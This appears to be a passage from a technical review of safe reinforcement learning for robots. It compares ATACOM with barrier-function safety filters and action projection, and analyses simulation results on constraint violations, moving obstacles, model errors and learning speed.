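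*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes initial feasibility, in which some policy can meet the constraints currently imposed, from endless feasibility, in which this remains possible forever. Initial feasibility can disappear after a single step. A robot arm's viability kernel is the set of states from which it can respect its limits forever. *VBOC* (2023) proves that if a state is in this kernel, so is any state with the same posture and a slower velocity in the same direction. The proof assumes that the motors can hold the arm against gravity in every posture.

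For acceleration control, ATACOM rewrites the constraint k ≤ 0 as k + K k̇ ≤ 0, which excludes the joint that can no longer avoid violating the original constraint. With K = 0.4 seconds, the left side for that joint is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, which violates the rewritten constraint. A robot that always satisfies the rewritten constraint also satisfies the original, because k̇ is at most −k/K, so k can never rise through zero. But the theorem then requires the robot to have enough braking power to keep satisfying the rewritten constraint.

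In discrete time, the robot also has to start braking earlier. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) requires the joint to have enough braking distance both now and at the end of the next control interval.

When the joint from the example is 10 cm from the end and moving at 0.7 metres per second, it needs 9.8 cm to stop, so it could still stop 2 mm before the end. If it kept that speed for one more interval of 20 milliseconds, it would be 8.6 cm from the end and could no longer stop in time. The rule therefore makes it brake at once, at about 2.1 metres per second squared or more.

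A velocity-controlled robot does not have this problem among fixed obstacles because it can stop, but stopping may not be enough when obstacles move. If two people approach the robot from opposite sides, it can keep its distance from each until the gap is too narrow, and by then no command satisfies both constraints. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ATACOM considers only single steps and that several moving objects can trap the robot. Avoiding the trap requires a constraint that takes the future into account, such as a learned estimate of later violations.

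## Comparison with safety filters that correct each action

A safety filter lets the policy propose any action and replaces the unsafe ones, usually with the nearest action that the constraints permit, a step called action projection. Like ATACOM, a filter needs a model of the robot and a set of constraint functions, but the two methods handle commands near a limit differently, which affects what the policy can learn there.

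### The nearest permitted action

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, put a quadratic program after the policy network. When the network proposes ã, the program solves

minimise ½‖a − ã‖² over a, subject to G a ≤ b.

The action a lists how far each joint should move in the next time step. A joint at position θ with an upper limit θ_max adds the constraint a ≤ θ_max − θ, and a speed limit adds a constraint that never changes. OptLayer leaves an action unchanged if it satisfies every constraint. During training, it also penalises the policy for proposing unsafe actions.

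An experiment without the filter shows why a penalty alone is not enough. A simulated two-joint arm had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. Its reward included a fixed penalty for each collision, so whatever the size of the penalty, the arm could learn about the obstacle only by hitting it. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With 1,000, it collided less often but stayed near its starting position instead of reaching for the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but 200 halved the number of collisions.

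The safety layer in Dalal and colleagues' *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) also corrects the policy's actions, but it uses a model learned from previously recorded data.

### The barrier condition and ATACOM's equality

OptLayer's joint-limit row lets a joint move right up to its limit in a single step. A control barrier function makes the robot slow down earlier. Let h = −k be the margin to a constraint, so that h is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The filter requires

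ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. After a violation, α(h) is negative, so the margin has to grow. To count as a control barrier function, h must allow some command within the motor limits to satisfy this condition in every state. With α(h) = βh, the condition is the same limit, −βk, that the hierarchical controllers place on a safety task.

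The margin changes at the rate ḣ = −(ψ + J_G u_s), where ψ is the constraint drift. The filter therefore finds the command nearest to the policy's proposal u_r by solving

minimise ‖u_s − u_r‖² over u_s, subject to ψ + J_G u_s ≤ α(h).

ATACOM's condition is

ψ + J_G u_s + α(μ) u_μ = 0.

In a safe state the slack μ equals the margin h. If both methods use the same α and the margin is positive, the slack command that balances ATACOM's equation is

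u_μ = −(ψ + J_G u_s) / α(h).

The barrier condition holds exactly when this number is at least −1, so it is the same as ATACOM's equality with a lower limit of −1 on the slack command. Liu and colleagues also relate the two conditions by a substitution of this kind. The equality is no stricter than the inequality, because u_μ can take whatever value balances the equation. The methods differ in how they choose among the commands that satisfy their conditions.

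### One limit, worked both ways

Suppose the sliding joint from the earlier example has no drift, the barrier condition uses α(h) = 10h, a gain of 10 per second, and ATACOM uses linear slack dynamics with β = 10. The policy commands 1 metre per second towards the end of the rail. At a margin of 10 cm, the barrier condition permits speeds up to 1 metre per second, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 1 cm, it permits only 0.1 metres per second. As calculated earlier, ATACOM moves the joint at 0.71 metres per second at 10 cm and 0.10 metres per second at 1 cm.

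The table adds a faster command and a retreat. All speeds are in metres per second.

| Margin | 1 towards the limit: filter | ATACOM | 3 towards the limit: filter | ATACOM | 1 away from the limit: filter | ATACOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 1.00 | 0.98 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 cm | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
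| 1 cm | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The filter and ATACOM give similar results when the joint approaches its limit in the ordinary way. Under a steady command of 1 metre per second, the joint's margin shrinks from 50 cm to 1 cm in 0.63 seconds with the filter and 0.69 seconds with ATACOM. The filter is better in the other two cases, because it caps the approach speed however large the command is and doesn't slow a retreat.

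Liu and colleagues write that the method based on a quadratic program "only modifies the desired action after a violation occurs". If "violation" means an unsafe state, the example contradicts them, because the filter removes 90% of the joint's speed while the joint is still 1 cm inside its limit. The statement is correct if "violation" means that the proposed action violates the barrier condition, which already happens in safe states. ATACOM starts to slow the joint gradually from far away, while the filter starts at a definite margin, 10 cm in this example.

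A steeper α moves that point closer to the limit. OptLayer's joint-limit row corresponds to a gain of one divided by the time step. Its time step is 10 milliseconds, so the gain is 100 per second, and a joint commanded at 1 radian per second keeps that speed until it is 0.01 radians from the limit. The statement is nearly true for a filter like this.

Once the joint is at its limit, the two methods handle a disturbance equally well in this example. Suppose an unmodelled push moves the joint outward at 0.05 metres per second while the policy keeps commanding it forward. The filter pushes the joint back at a speed of 10 times the violation per second, so the joint settles 5 mm past the limit, as it did under ATACOM with λ = 10 per second.

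### The quadrotor comparison

The statement is part of an explanation of why ATACOM was safer than a barrier filter in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. A simulated Crazyflie 2, a small quadrotor, had to follow a target along a figure of eight without hitting the surrounding walls. Its state has 13 dimensions, and it takes four commands. One constraint combines the quadrotor's height with its vertical speed, and the others limit how far it may tilt, depending on its distance from the walls.

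The comparison used two solvers for the filter. OSQP computes only the corrected action, while CvxpyLayers also computes how that action changes with the proposed action. Each method trained both in an ideal simulator and with random disturbances to the quadrotor's translation. One measure was the share of all training episodes that stayed safe, so the comparison covers exploration as well as the final policy. ATACOM was safer and less affected by the disturbances.

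Earlier braking is a plausible reason for the quadrotor result. At 10 cm in the one-joint example, ATACOM moves at 0.71 metres per second where the barrier condition would permit 1 metre per second, which leaves room for an unexpected push. But a filter with a lower gain also brakes earlier. With a gain of 5 per second, it would start to slow a command of 1 metre per second at 20 cm. The quadrotor result therefore depends on the settings of both methods and doesn't establish that quadratic programs are less safe in general.

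ATACOM also needed less computation per action, but this saved only 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run because the learning algorithm took up most of the time. The saving can be much larger when the rest of the training is fast, as in Guo and colleagues' multi-robot simulations.

### Many proposals, one motion

At a margin of 1 cm, the filter reduces every command between 0.1 and 1 metre per second to 0.1. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and analyse its effect on learning. They prove that all unsafe actions that lie perpendicular to the safe set's boundary from the same boundary point lead to the same executed action, and so to the same expected return.

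The consequences depend on whether engineers treat the filter as part of the environment. If they do, the critic learns the value of the proposed actions, and an accurate critic assigns the same value to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action. If the policy's mean command is 0.8 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost every sample produces the same motion, and the actor gets no signal that a low enough command would change it.

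Engineers can also treat the filter as part of the policy. The critic then sees only executed actions, and the learning algorithm computes how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For the two sliding joints on one rail, whenever the filter is correcting the hand's speed, this derivative is

[ ½ −½ ; −½ ½ ],

which is the null-space projector from the first section. It removes any change that would only alter the hand's speed. The actor can still learn how to divide the motion between the joints, but not that it should ask for a slower approach.

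Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value function. For algorithms with stochastic policies and a critic that estimates only state values, the updates are also identical if training starts from the same networks. With deterministic policies the arrangements differ, and aliasing is usually more harmful when the filter is part of the policy. This is because the filter's derivative always removes the same directions from the gradient, whereas an imperfect critic may still have some slope where the true values are flat.

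With TD3, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy, the filter worked better as part of the environment than as part of the policy on three of four simulated tasks. It worked slightly worse on the fourth, balancing a pendulum. On a planar quadrotor task, the average return was −49 with the filter in the environment and −66 with it in the policy. The filter intervened 194 times on average when it was in the environment, so the trained policy depended on it almost constantly.

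A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the critic's gradient. With the heaviest penalty tested, the quadrotor's return rose to −43 and interventions fell to 46. The same penalty weight lowered the return from −34 to −48 in a navigation task and from −12 to −45 on the pendulum, so the weight needs tuning for each task. With an extra loss or a separate critic for the penalties, treating the filter as part of the policy worked as well as or better than treating it as part of the environment with penalties, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Pham and colleagues had already combined an update on the proposed action, including its penalty, with an update on the executed action.

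ATACOM also normally works as part of the environment. While every margin is positive, it turns different commands into different motions, as in the earlier example of the hand and the wall, so exact aliasing does not occur.

When the sliding joint is 1 cm from its limit, however, the differences between commands' effects are only a tenth as large, and a critic that learns from noisy data may miss them. ATACOM scales the whole range from −1 to 1 down to −0.1 to 0.1, including commands that move the joint away from the limit, whereas the filter gives 45% of that range the same effect and leaves the rest unscaled. When the slack reaches its tolerance of 10⁻⁶ metres, ATACOM scales commands by about 0.00001, which for learning is hardly different from aliasing. Clipping at the motors can also restore exact aliasing, since every command above the speed limit then has the same effect.

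Markgraf and colleagues did not test ATACOM, and their theory doesn't cover SAC, the algorithm used in most ATACOM experiments. It is reasonable to expect ATACOM to reduce the problem when the robot is some distance from its limits, but their results don't measure by how much. ATACOM has a clear advantage when a learning algorithm needs the derivative of the safe command, because its explicit formula provides the derivative without a differentiable solver.

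### When no action satisfies every limit

Markgraf and colleagues assume that the set of safe actions is never empty. Liu and colleagues see an advantage in ATACOM because it still returns a least-squares compromise when a strict quadratic program has no solution. But a quadratic program can do the same if the engineer adds relaxation variables.

Take the earlier case of the hand caught between the wall and a box that advances at 0.3 metres per second. With v for the hand's velocity, the limits are v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0.3, and a relaxed filter solves

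minimise ½(v − v_r)² + ½ρ(δ₁² + δ₂²) over v, δ₁ and δ₂,

subject to v ≤ δ₁ and v ≥ 0.3 − δ₂,

where v_r is the proposed velocity, δ₁ and δ₂ are the relaxation variables, and ρ sets the price of missing a limit. If the policy proposes 0.6 and ρ is 100, the filter returns 0.152 metres per second, almost the same unsafe compromise as ATACOM's 0.15.

Relaxation can let the robot violate a limit even when the limits don't conflict. Suppose only the wall is present, the hand is touching it, and the policy commands 1 metre per second towards it. With ρ = 100, the relaxed filter lets the hand move forward at about 1 cm per second, because a small violation adds less to the filter's objective than rejecting the whole command would. With a barrier gain of 10 per second, the hand comes to rest 1 mm past the limit. A linear penalty with a large enough weight prevents this violation. So do the ranked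 quadratic programs, which minimize the relaxation variables before matching the policy's command as closely as possible.

A filter can also include the motor limits as constraints in its quadratic program. In the earlier example of the hand retreating from an obstacle, ATACOM commanded a higher speed for joint 1 than the motor could deliver. If the policy proposes no motion, a quadratic program with both speed limits finds the safe split of 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second. ATACOM's formula contains no motor limits, so it cannot make this adjustment.

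### Correcting a trained policy and limiting joint commands

Some filters are applied only after training. *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes iKinQP-RL, which helps a trained policy avoid obstacles that were absent during training. The policy outputs the next joint positions, and a quadratic program computes a path towards them that stays at least 1.5 cm from obstacles and within the joints' position and speed limits. The robot follows about half of this path before the policy outputs a new target. If the arm is already too close to an obstacle, it moves to a failsafe position.

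The test used a simulated seven-joint Kinova arm that had learned with SAC to carry an object across a table. Spalter and colleagues then added a block in one of three positions. Without correction, the arm always completed the task but hit something in 32%, 86% or 100% of episodes, depending on the block's position. With correction, it had no collisions and always kept at least 1.67 cm of clearance. It completed every attempt for two of the positions and 83% for the third, where the block stood directly in the way.

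The collision constraint covers stationary obstacles in known positions. The program represents these obstacles with simplified shapes, and the arm has to follow the corrected path accurately. SAC trained the policy without this filter, so iKinQP-RL does not provide safe exploration.

Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, deal with a narrower problem, namely how much each joint's position command may change in one time step. Their method, DD-SRad, needs no correction step. For each joint it computes

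a_new = a_old + R u/√(1 + u²),

where u is the policy's output for that joint and R is the joint's rate limit or the distance to its position limit, whichever is smaller. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1. With R = 0.2, an output of 1 changes the command by 0.141 and an output of 3 changes it by 0.190, and no output can change it by more than 0.2.

Like ATACOM, DD-SRad gives the policy a safe action space, although only for these limits. Different outputs give different commands as long as R is positive, but the slope at u = 3 is only 3% of its value near zero. Liao and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large outputs.

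Treating each joint separately permits a much larger set of changes than an earlier mapping, which confines all the changes to one ball whose radius is the slowest joint's limit. For a simulated four-legged robot with four joints limited to 0.2 and four to 0.5, the permitted set has about 2,500 times the ball's volume. With SAC, DD-SRad earned an average return of 3,112 on this robot, compared with 1,998 for a method that clips commands to the same set. DD-SRad's standard deviation over five runs was 788, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but it had the highest average in all eight combinations of task and algorithm with tight limits.

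Liao and colleagues prove that every command stays within the joint's rate and position limits with probability 1, however the policy behaves. The proof does not cover the resulting motion, so it does not rule out collisions or falls. In simulation on rough ground, a Unitree H1 humanoid stayed within every rate limit but fell in 49% of test episodes.

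## Simulation experiments on how often constraints are violated

ATACOM's theory rules out constraint violations only under conditions that no digital controller fully meets, so researchers need experiments to measure how often violations occur. Most of these measurements come from simulation. In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested the method with a perfect model of the robot. In 2025, they sent up to ten moving obstacles across the robot's path, and in a separate test they gave the controller a wrong speed limit.

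### Five learning algorithms with a perfect model

The 2021 experiments used a point on a circle, a three-joint arm that moves in a plane, and a seven-joint KUKA arm. Liu and colleagues tested each task with three off-policy algorithms, SAC, TD3 and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and two on-policy algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They ran every setting 25 times. For both arms, the controller computed motor torques from a dynamics model that matched the simulated arm exactly, so tracking errors could not add to the violations.

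In the simplest task, the point had to travel along the unit circle to a target at (1, 0) while staying above y = −0.5 and keeping its speed along each axis below 1. Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with two simpler safeguards. Early termination ended the episode once a violation exceeded 0.4. The other safeguard kept only ATACOM's error-correction term, which pulls the point back towards the circle, and added it to the policy's chosen acceleration. The table gives the approximate upper end of the range of largest violations shown in their plots, across all the algorithm settings they tried.

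| Algorithm | ATACOM | Error correction alone | Early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| TD3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| SAC | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| TRPO | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| PPO | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

If the value of 0.07 came from the circle constraint, then x² + y² was 1.07 and the point was outside the circle by about 3.4% of its radius. With error correction alone, the point moved two to three times as far outside, because the correction acts only after the point has left the circle and the policy can push it outwards again at every step. ATACOM removes most of that push in advance. The early termination figures mainly reflect the chosen threshold, and a lower one would have produced smaller violations and shorter episodes.

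ATACOM's remaining violations are more likely to come from how the 2021 version handled accelerations than from the size of the time step. The time step is too short to explain them, because at 100 steps a second and a speed of 1, a step along the tangent raises x² + y² by only 0.0001. The 2021 version used the echelon form, in which the policy sets the horizontal acceleration, which determines the vertical one. Near the target the circle is almost vertical, so a small horizontal acceleration requires a large vertical one. At y = 0.1, a command of 5 to the right requires about 50 downwards. The algorithm clips this to the limit of 10, which leaves an outward component of about 4. The policy earns most of its reward in this region. The 2025 version replaced the echelon form with a smooth basis that avoids these extreme ratios, so the circle results may overstate the violations of the current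 method.

The planar arm had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal while keeping its mallet inside the table's edges and its joints within their position and speed limits. There was no equality constraint. In the plots for ATACOM, the largest value of the position constraints stays at or just below zero for all five algorithms, which means no violation. Joint speeds exceeded their limit of 2.36 radians per second by 0.1 to 0.2 in some settings. In a second task, where the arm had to stop an incoming puck, the position constraints reached about 0.01, or 1 cm if the constraint was a table edge.

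For the hitting task, Liu and colleagues also trained DDPG both without constraints and with the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. ATACOM had the smallest violations of the three. The safety layer failed to learn the joint-speed constraint properly, even though the comparison left out the unprotected exploration that it needs at the start. But ATACOM had the exact constraints and dynamics, while the safety layer had to estimate from data how actions affect the constraints. The result therefore shows the value of a correct model more than it shows which method would be safer if both had the same information.

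The KUKA arm had the hardest task because its mallet also had to stay exactly at table height. Its largest violations were between about 0.01 and 0.035, depending on the algorithm and the stage of training, and its average violation was between 0.0025 and 0.0045. These numbers cover constraints with different units. A violation of 0.03 means 3 cm for the mallet's height, but less than half a degree for a joint with a limit of 2 radians, because the joint constraints compare squared angles.

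With SAC, Liu and colleagues also compared ATACOM with Riemannian motion policies, which repel the arm from obstacles and joint limits with artificial forces. A strong enough learned command can overcome these forces. The largest violations with these policies reached 0.5, more than ten times those with ATACOM. The arm scored slightly higher than with ATACOM by the end of training, but only by making fast movements that broke the constraints and a real arm could not carry out.

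A further test on the KUKA arm varied the simulator's time step while the policy kept choosing 50 actions a second. The arm learned to hit the puck with steps of 1, 2 and 4 milliseconds but learned poorly with steps of 20. Liu and colleagues conclude that more frequent measurement and correction reduces violations. However, they list the same correction gain, 500 per second, for all four settings. In the discrete-time formula, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − 500Δt, where Δt is the time step in seconds. That factor is 0.5 at 1 millisecond, 0 at 2, −1 at 4 and −9 at 20. At 20 milliseconds, the correction overshoots so far that the error grows until the acceleration limits stop it. A lower gain might have worked at that rate, so the test doesn't separate the effect of slow control from that of a badly matched gain.

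### Moving obstacles

In the 2025 obstacle experiment, which involved no learning, Liu and colleagues passed the commands of a hand-written policy through ATACOM. The policy always steers a point robot straight towards its target, at a speed that increases with the distance. An episode counted as a success if the robot reached the target within 1,000 time steps without a collision.

The simulations used 2, 6 or 10 obstacles, whose top speed was 50%, 100% or 150% of the robot's. The obstacles either circled their starting points or moved at random. ATACOM received the obstacles' exact velocities, estimates calculated from noisy positions, or no velocities, in which case it treated every obstacle as stationary. Each of the 54 combinations ran for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

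| Obstacle speed | Obstacles | Circling: exact | Estimated | None | Random: exact | Estimated | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 100 | 99 | 87 |
| 50% | 6 | 100 | 97 | 74 | 100 | 97 | 68 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 93 | 55 | 100 | 93 | 51 |
| 100% | 2 | 100 | 95 | 87 | 100 | 97 | 86 |
| 100% | 6 | 100 | 87 | 53 | 99 | 92 | 63 |
| 100% | 10 | 90 | 64 | 34 | 98 | 83 | 45 |
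| 150% | 2 | 98 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 97 | 85 |
| 150% | 6 | 93 | 71 | 38 | 98 | 90 | 60 |
| 150% | 10 | 87 | 58 | 24 | 96 | 80 | 46 |

Velocity measurements mattered even in the easiest setting, two slow obstacles, where 13% of episodes failed when the controller treated the obstacles as stationary. With ten fast obstacles on circular paths, the success rate was 87% with exact velocities, 58% with estimates and 24% with none. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error with 1,000 episodes is at most about three percentage points.

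The estimates were poor partly because of how Liu and colleagues produced them. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each position and took the difference between measurements. If the controller simply subtracts successive positions at 100 steps a second, the error in the velocity has a standard deviation of

√2 × 0.03 / 0.01 ≈ 4.2

units of distance per second. Averaging over several measurements would reduce this error but would also delay the estimate. A real tracking system could therefore do better or worse than the middle columns suggest, depending on its noise and its delay.

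Failures also remained when the velocities were exact, because some obstacles were faster than the robot. If the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and an obstacle approaches head-on at 1.5, the gap shrinks at 0.5 metres per second even while the robot retreats as fast as it can. A margin of 20 cm then lasts 0.4 seconds. Stepping aside could still prevent the collision, but ATACOM's drift compensation pushes the robot directly away from a single obstacle. Any sideways motion has to come from the policy, and this policy moves sideways only if the target lies in that direction.

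At equal speeds, the robot can outrun any one obstacle. With ten obstacles, failures occurred when several closed in at once and left the robot with no safe command, as when two people approach a robot from opposite sides. Liu and colleagues suggest designing the constraints with reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a robot can still avoid a collision.

The experiment measures how much protection ATACOM gives a simple policy, so the failure rate during learning could be higher or lower. A trained policy might learn to go around a crowd of obstacles, which the simple policy never does, while an untrained policy that wanders at random might get trapped more often. The success rate also combines safety with performance, because a robot that touches nothing but arrives too late counts as a failure.

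### A wrong speed limit

The third experiment measured violations during training on a task much closer to real use. A simulated KUKA arm learned to hit an air hockey puck into a goal under 21 constraints. Fourteen keep the seven joints within their ranges, two keep the mallet between a minimum and a maximum height, three keep it inside the table's edges, and two keep other parts of the arm above the table. The policy chose joint velocities 50 times a second, and a separate controller turned them into torques 1,000 times a second, so this simulation included tracking errors, unlike the 2021 simulation.

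Liu and colleagues changed only the top joint speed in the nominal model, setting it to 50%, 80%, 90%, 100%, 110%, 120% or 150% of the true value. They trained SAC for 3 million steps, with five runs per setting. The violation rate is the percentage of training episodes in which the arm broke at least one constraint.

With the correct speed limit, the rate was 0.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the low control frequency and to tracking errors. If an episode lasts two seconds, as in the 2021 version of the task, 3 million steps make up 30,000 episodes, and about 30 of them would contain a violation. That is very low for a policy that starts with no skill, but the rate doesn't show whether the mallet went 1 mm or 5 cm too far.

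Underestimating the speed limit generally led to fewer violations than overestimating it. If the modeled limit is half the true one, the motors can carry out every command, but the arm moves more slowly than it could. If the modeled limit is 150% of the true one, some commands exceed the true limit, and the tracking controller reduces them to that limit.

Reducing one joint's speed but not the others' can change the direction of the whole motion. In the earlier example, clipping sent the hand into the wall this way. Here it can raise or lower the mallet, which must stay within a thin layer.

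A higher assumed speed limit also improved performance, because the arm hit the puck harder and scored more often. An engineer who tuned the model for reward alone would therefore tend to set the limit unsafely high. The correct value gave a good compromise between performance and safety. When the true limit is uncertain, a slight underestimate would be more cautious, provided the surroundings are fixed. If the arm also had to avoid a person, an assumed limit that is too low could prevent it from retreating as fast as its motors allow.

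The experiment covers only one kind of model error, which does harm mainly in one direction. Other errors, such as wrong link lengths, would shift the computed position of the mallet, and a more cautious speed limit would not correct that.

### Three measures that cannot be pooled

The 2021 tests recorded how large the violations were, the obstacle test counted successful episodes, and the air hockey test counted training episodes with a violation. The same two robots can rank differently under these measures. For example, one robot might pass a limit by 1 mm for a single time step in every episode, while another stays safe in 999 episodes out of 1,000 but passes the limit by 10 cm for 20 time steps in the remaining one. The first robot has smaller violations, but the second has fewer episodes with a violation.

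| Measure | Small violation in every episode | One large violation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest violation | 1 mm | 100 mm |
| Share of episodes with a violation | 100% | 0.1% |
| Sum of violations over time steps, average per episode | 1 mm | 2 mm |

The first robot is a hundred times safer if we compare the largest violation, but the second is a thousand times safer if we compare the share of episodes with a violation. The two are nearly equal if we compare the sum of violations. Magliano and colleagues used this sum in their 2026 simulations and reported values close to zero for every version of ATACOM they tested. For a mallet near a table, the large violation is clearly worse, because 1 mm may only scratch the surface while 10 cm could break the arm. If the limit marks the edge of a high-voltage area, any contact may be unacceptable, so the share of episodes is the better measure.

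Converting one measure into another requires the full record of every violation. The largest violation also tends to grow with the number of episodes, and the share of episodes with a violation grows with episode length. The 2021 KUKA task set the mallet's height with an equality constraint. A simulated mallet is almost never at exactly the right height, so nearly every episode would count as a violation without a tolerance. The 2025 version built in a tolerance by replacing the exact height with an upper and a lower limit. Part of the low rate of 0.1% may come from this change in the task and not from the improvements to ATACOM.

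The policies differed as well. The 0.1% rate covers a policy's entire training, including its first random movements, whereas the obstacle test used a fixed policy. The quadrotor comparison measured the share of safe training episodes, which is closer to the air hockey measure, but the robot, constraints and disturbances were different. An average of these results would therefore not describe any actual robot.

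### What the simulations left out

In all three sets of experiments, ATACOM had the exact constraints. It used the same table height, joint limits and obstacle sizes as the simulator, so the results include no violations caused by a wrong table height or obstacle size.

Sensor noise was mostly absent too, and the obstacle test included it only in the positions used to estimate velocities. Gu and colleagues added random noise to the constraints in simulated circle and air hockey tasks, and compared ATACOM with their own version, which keeps an extra margin for the noise. They report that their version improved safety by 50% over ATACOM on air hockey. The low violation rate in noise-free tests may therefore depend largely on measurements more accurate than a real robot's.

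Even a detailed simulation can contain effects that the nominal model lacks. Magliano and colleagues suggest that faster motion may cause small violations in their KUKA simulations because ATACOM's model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller. A real arm adds friction, flexible joints and communication delays, which also tend to matter more at high speed.

Physical contact is the other large omission. Collisions between the arm and the table were switched off in the 2021 KUKA task, so the episode continued unaffected after a violation of 3 cm. On hardware, the table would stop the mallet and the motors would keep pushing. The damage would depend on the speed and force of the impact, which none of the three measures records.

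## Simulation experiments on how much experience learning takes

Constraints also change how quickly a robot learns, which matters most on hardware. Liu and colleagues' simulated training runs in air hockey used 3 million steps, and they estimate that the same number on a real robot would take more than 100 hours, including resets.

Restricting exploration to the constraint manifold should speed up learning. An equality constraint removes a dimension from the search, which can greatly reduce the number of parameters to learn. For example, a policy that needs seven adjustable weights along each axis has 343 weights in three dimensions and 49 in two. Avoiding crashes also saves experience, though the saving is limited in simulation because resets use no time steps. If an arm crashes in 30% of its attempts, on average halfway through, it loses 15% of its time steps. An arm that cannot crash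 also needs no collision penalty in its reward. In the OptLayer experiments, a heavy penalty kept the arm near its starting position.

The main reason to expect slower learning is that ATACOM scales down commands near a limit. A robot whose random commands shrink to a tenth of their size explores much less of its surroundings in the same number of steps. The best-scoring motion may also be unsafe, in which case a constrained learner can never find it.

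### Reaching in three dimensions and in two

Lundell and colleagues studied the effect of extra constraints using one seven-joint arm of a simulated ABB YuMi robot. A point on the gripper had to reach a target in a space containing an obstacle. In the first version of the task, the arm had no protection. In the second, avoiding the obstacle took priority over reaching the target. The third added another high-priority task that kept the point on a plane, so the policy had to search only two dimensions.

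Each version had ten trials of at most 300 attempts, and the policy stayed unchanged for the first 15 attempts. A trial with a collision counted as unsuccessful.

| | Reaching only | With obstacle avoidance | With obstacle avoidance and plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Trials that converged | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Policy weights | 747 | 747 | 98 |
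| Initial noise setting γ | 4 | 4 | 0.001 |

The successful trials took 84.4 attempts on average.

With only ten trials per version, the collision counts are weak evidence about how often a trial has a collision. Zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, because a method with that rate would still get through ten trials without a collision about one time in twenty. But each trial contains many attempts. No trial in the second version converged or had a collision, so if all ten ran to the limit, the arm made 3,000 attempts without hitting anything. This is much better evidence that a single attempt is safe, even though attempts within a trial are not independent.

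The difference in convergence is far too large to be due to chance. Even a true convergence rate of 26% in three dimensions would be well below the rate of at least 74% inferred from ten successes out of ten in two dimensions. The cause of the difference is harder to determine, because the plane was not the only thing that changed.

The noise changed most. Lundell and colleagues set its variance to γ times a factor that shrinks as the best rewards rise. γ was 4,000 times as large in the first two versions as in the third, so for the same rewards the standard deviation of the noise was about 63 times as large. Noise on that scale could prevent learning by throwing the hand far from the target, where attempts earn nearly the same reward and the algorithm can't distinguish better ones from worse ones. The distance d to the target affects the reward only at the last time step of an attempt, through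 a factor of exp(−10d²). If d is in metres, this factor is 0.90 at 10 cm but only 0.08 at 50 cm, and it is almost flat beyond that.

The policy also used more bump-shaped functions in three dimensions, with 249 for each direction of motion compared with 49 in the plane. Their width depends on their number, and it was 4.5% of the largest distance between two centres in three dimensions, down from 10% in the plane. Each attempt in three dimensions therefore gave the learner less information about neighbouring weights. The plane also presumably contained the target, since the gripper learned to reach it in every trial. If so, the constraint supplied one of the target's three coordinates before learning began.

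Lundell and colleagues attribute the failures to this type of policy, which scales poorly to high-dimensional spaces, and conclude that the extra constraint helped learning most. That is plausible, but to show it they would have needed to run the three-dimensional task with the smaller noise. The unprotected arm and the arm with obstacle avoidance both failed in every trial, so the experiment shows that obstacle avoidance alone was not enough for this learner to succeed, but not whether avoiding crashes speeds up learning.

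Yang and colleagues report that their null-space method learned safely and efficiently on several simulated tasks with redundant robots. However, the method also used constraint phases, which supply knowledge of the task much as the plane did, and a penalty for violations. The results therefore support the combination more than they support the safety constraints alone.

### What damping costs

The earlier comparison of slack functions on a point robot tests damping more directly, because Liu and colleagues changed only the slack function and its parameter β. The robot did not hit the obstacle in any of the 25 runs per setting, but heavier damping led to lower rewards.

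At the smallest β of 0.3, damping affects the whole room. Take a robot halfway between two opposite walls, each one unit of distance away. With linear slack, a command towards either wall moves it at

1/√(1 + 1/0.3² + 1/0.3²) ≈ 0.21

of the commanded speed, because both walls contribute to the damping. With exponential slack the factor is 0.24. This is a small difference, but it grows with distance from the walls, and only the linear version was too slow to reach the target before the episode ended. With β = 10, both factors are at least 0.99.

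A robot can earn lower rewards without learning more slowly. The reward at each time step was the negative distance to the target, so a slow robot loses reward even after it has learned the best route. If two robots start 1 metre from the target and drive straight at it, one at 1 metre per second and the other at half that speed, then at 100 steps a second the first collects a total reward of about −50 on the way and the second about −100, although they have learned equally well. Liu and colleagues interpret the lower rewards as later arrivals. To measure learning speed separately, one could count the training steps each setting takes to reach, for example, 90% of its own final reward.

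### Damping only the approach

Much of this damping doesn't improve safety, because it also slows a robot that is moving away from a limit. ATACOM-DC, the version with directional constraints that Magliano and colleagues published in July 2026, damps a command only for the constraints that the command would move the robot toward.

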